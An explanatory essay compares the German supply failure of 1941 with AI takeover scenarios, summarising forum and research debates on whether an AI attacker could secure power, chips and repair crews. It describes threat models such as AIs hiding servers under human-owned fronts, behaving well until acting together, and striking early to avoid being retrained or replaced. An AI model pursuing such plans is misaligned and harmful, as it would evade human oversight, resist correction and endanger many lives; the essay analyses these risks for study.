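Logistics had come up in an earlier debate about whether one group could use a lead in AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough superiority to take over the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that it could, even if AI advanced gradually. He compared the group to a country 30 years ahead of its rivals, as the Germany of 1939 would have been in the world of 1910. If AI sped up technological progress ten to a hundred times, a lead of four months to three years would be equivalent to that 30-year lead.

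In *All of ryan_b's Comments + Replies*, the forum user ryan_b objected that this Germany would have lost the international trade its war effort depended on. Tsarist Russia, for example, could not have sold it the goods that the Soviet Union supplied until 1941.

Kokotajlo agreed that the German economy would collapse, but answered that the army would first conquer western Europe and use its industry. Failing that, he said, Germany could reorganise its economy in a year or two and then conquer the world.

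In reply, ryan_b argued that Germany could not even conquer western Europe, because it did not have enough fuel and ammunition in stock and European industry in 1910 made too little fuel and steel to keep the German army moving. The Germans would win wherever their tanks arrived, but ryan_b expected the tanks "to literally run out of gas". ryan_b credited van Creveld's 1977 history of military supply with shaping this way of thinking. Kokotajlo allowed that the objection might be right and called himself "just an armchair general". He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the post's key arguments was "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version.

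Kokotajlo may have conceded too much about the first few weeks. Germany's stocks of motor petrol at the end of 1940 would have lasted about twelve weeks at the 1941 rate of use, and France had fallen in six. Stocks in 1939 may have been smaller, but Germany would also have brought its plants for making petrol from coal. The objection about fuel is much stronger against his hope that Germany could live on captured resources. Even in 1940, the conquered countries of western Europe depended on imported oil, and in 1910 they needed far less of it.

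Better weapons may also fail to achieve what the attacker wants. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most of the serious weapons there dated from a war that had ended in 1989, yet ryan_b counts the invasion as a political defeat. The same comments suggest that several AIs might each be able to take over at some point, perhaps at the same time, but hold back because none could be sure of success. Neither ryan_b nor Kokotajlo was certain what the Afghan case implied for AI.

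### Outnumbering people

Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs could win without being smarter than people. He imagines a system, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training it takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

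Such a population would be hard to supply. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it can run ten copies, so 300 million copies would need 30 million chips. At 1 kW each, including cooling, the chips would draw 30 GW, close to Britain's average electricity use. Most of the AIs would stop when the grid failed. One critic adds that companies would struggle to manage so many new workers, and that most inventions still need prototypes, trials and factories before they are useful.

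Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down the AIs if most of the servers were in a few known places. The AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might own it on paper, which would make it hard for the authorities to recognise. Meanwhile most of the AIs would behave well, and their numbers and economic role would grow. He compares them to rebels who avoid hopeless isolated attacks and wait for a chance to act together.

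In *Takeover Not Required*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, goes further and expects people to put superintelligent systems in charge of important parts of the economy. The systems could then use these to build a power supply and supply chains beyond human supervision, without doing anything hostile.

A third participant in the discussion under Byrnes's post similarly argued that an AI without nanotechnology would need robot mines and robot factories, and therefore human approval until it had built them. The participant expected the AI to get this approval easily by promising profits to companies and more power to powerful people. The commenter who had raised logistics largely agreed, but thought it mattered a great deal whether the process took weeks or years.

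Both sides of the debate therefore expect an AI attacker to need a supply base. They disagree mainly about how quickly it could get one and whether people would notice.

### Losing supply by winning

In 1941 each advance lengthened the German army's supply lines but did not damage the mines and factories in Germany that supplied it. An AI attacker without its own supply base would depend on the society it was attacking for electricity, spare parts and technicians. Damaging that society would weaken the attacker at any distance, and a successful attack could cut off its supplies.

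Germany did something similar on a smaller scale when it invaded the Soviet Union, which was selling it oil. Its army could carry on because it still had oil from Romania and petrol made from German coal. An AI that had attacked its only supplier would have no alternative source.

Modest damage to industry might be enough to bring an AI attack to its culminating point. Suppose the AI depends on a chain of ten industries, each needing the output of the one before, and the attack cuts each industry's yield by 10 per cent. The last industry then delivers only 35 per cent of its former output (0.9¹⁰). Real economies hold stocks and find substitutes, and the Soviet Union raised its tank output in 1941 while losing much of its heavy industry. But Soviet workers and managers were trying to keep their factories going, and they would have had much less reason to do so for the invader.

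Clausewitz described a rare exception in which an attack gains strength because the defender weakens faster. It would be hard for an AI to achieve this by destroying power plants. Many people could survive for weeks or months without electricity, though they would suffer terribly, whereas a data centre stops within days at most, once its backup generators run out of fuel.

An AI could use captured equipment and supplies more easily than the Germans could. Soviet track and petrol both had to be altered before German machines could use them. An AI would run on the same chips and electricity as everyone else, so it could use almost any computer it captured. It would in this sense resemble European armies before 1914, which, according to ryan_b, drawing on van Creveld, lived on food and equipment captured from the enemy until guns and railways differed too much between countries.

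But those armies also needed a base. Davie's *Supplying War*, an essay for the fortieth anniversary of van Creveld's book, argues that the book overstates how much they took from the country around them. A large army needed more than its immediate surroundings could provide. In the Seven Years War, the contractors who fed the French army in Germany tried hard to buy food there but apparently still relied mainly on France. An AI that lived on captured goods would face a similar limit, because chips and panels do not grow back as crops do.

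### Four kinds of attack

The German attack lost strength because its base was far away, carrying supplies wore out its transport, captured goods could not make up for its shortages, and the defender grew stronger. The table applies these conditions to four kinds of AI attack. For an AI, the work of repair crews largely fills the role that transport had in the German attack.

| Attack | Supply base | Repair and transport | Captured goods | Human strength | Culminating point |
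|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early strike with no base | The society under attack | Few robots, no willing crews | Chips and panels, little labour | Grows if people survive the first blow | Likely within days or weeks |
| Working through the human economy | Other people's, for a price | Paid workers | Unnecessary while it can buy | Grows if people discover the plan | Likely only after exposure |
| Strike after industry is automated | Its own | Robots | Useful but not essential | Falls as people come to rely on AI | Perhaps never |
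| Destruction without holding territory | Needed only until the damage is done | Very little | Unnecessary | Matters only if people can respond in time | Probably too late to help |

An AI that attacked early, before it had a base of its own, would fit the German pattern best. It would have to win before the grid failed or keep enough power plants running by force. Keeping the plants running would require the help of a very large number of people, perhaps the tens of millions that Lee suggested. Davie names a longer campaign than planned as one cause of the German supply failure, and an AI that relied on a quick human collapse would take the same risk. It would have a better chance if it already had robots and solar power in many places, but those would give it the base that this case assumes it lacks.

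An AI that worked through the human economy would have no supply problem as long as people traded with it. Its base would grow with the economy, and it would have no reason to damage either. But if it were discovered, its suppliers could cut it off. Its dependence would also give people bargaining power. In a separate online debate, some participants argued that people could offer an AI enforceable contracts, which AIs plotting to overthrow the legal system could not offer one another, and that a single AI might gain by exposing the rest. Others doubted that people would offer enough or could tell which AI was honest.

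If people gradually handed over their mines, power plants and armed forces, an AI might gain power without any attack in Clausewitz's sense. It would have no front to advance and no enemy army to outlast. We can therefore learn little from the German case about a transfer of power that the defenders themselves funded.

If an AI struck after automation, the defenders would have the supply problem that the attacker had in 1941. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra says AIs would seem to need self-sufficiency before they could drive humanity extinct. Once robots could repair power plants and make chips, the AI could keep operating without human workers, while people would depend on supplies from industries that their enemy ran. In the debate about bargaining, one participant argued that a country such as France might protect its grid from a first strike and still lose to robot forces built in the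 United States and China.

Even an automated economy could run down if fighting destroyed its chip factories faster than robots could rebuild them, or if rival AIs fought one another. But these would be ordinary risks of industrial war, and the AI would no longer depend on the people it was attacking.

Waiting for automation would also be risky for the AI. Forecasts of when AI could do without people differ by decades. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so even a ten-year plan would need many successive models to share the same goal. An AI that expected its owners to replace or retrain it might attack too early, much as Halder pressed for another advance in November 1941 because he thought time favoured the Soviet Union.

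Supply limits protect defenders least against an attacker that wants only to destroy. Clausewitz's culminating point matters because an attacker normally has to hold what it has taken until peace comes, but a purely destructive attacker needs supplies only until the damage is done. An AI might attack this way because it has no long-term goals, or because it wrongly believes it could survive. AI Impacts treats such an attack as a real risk but doubts that a power-seeking AI would choose it. That doubt is reasonable if the AI understands its own supply chain well, but it could misjudge its supplies as the German staff did, who expected to win in a few months despite warnings about fuel, tyres and distance.

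### Where the comparison with 1941 fails

An AI can replace its losses in ways that no army can. Germany needed years to raise and train a soldier and dozens of trains to move a division, while a company can copy an AI system to another data centre over a cable. Each copy still needs chips and power, so the supply of these would limit how many copies could run at once.

Soldiers who run out of food die or surrender, but an AI that loses power remains intact on its storage drives for as long as the drives last. Anyone who restored the electricity and switched the computers back on might restart it. A culminating point could therefore be a pause for an AI, unless people used the time to find and erase the copies.

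In 1941 the Soviet Union could move factories beyond the Urals, out of German reach, but people under attack from an AI that had spread through their computer networks might have no such rear area. They could disconnect equipment, but this would hurt their economy, and they would need to know which systems to trust.

The evidence is also much weaker than for 1941, where historians can settle some disputes with train counts and fuel returns. Nobody has observed an AI attack of this kind, and most of the arguments about supply come from informal online exchanges. Byrnes wrote that he had not thought very hard about what a superintelligence would do, and that his suggestions might not be its best options. It is well established that today's data centres depend on human workers, but estimates of how long an AI would take to escape that dependence are mostly guesswork.

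An attack that stalled could still kill enormous numbers of people. Millions of Soviet prisoners and civilians died even though the German plan failed, many of them in Leningrad, which the Germans never took. An AI whose victory cut off its own electricity would also cut off the water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries that the survivors depended on.
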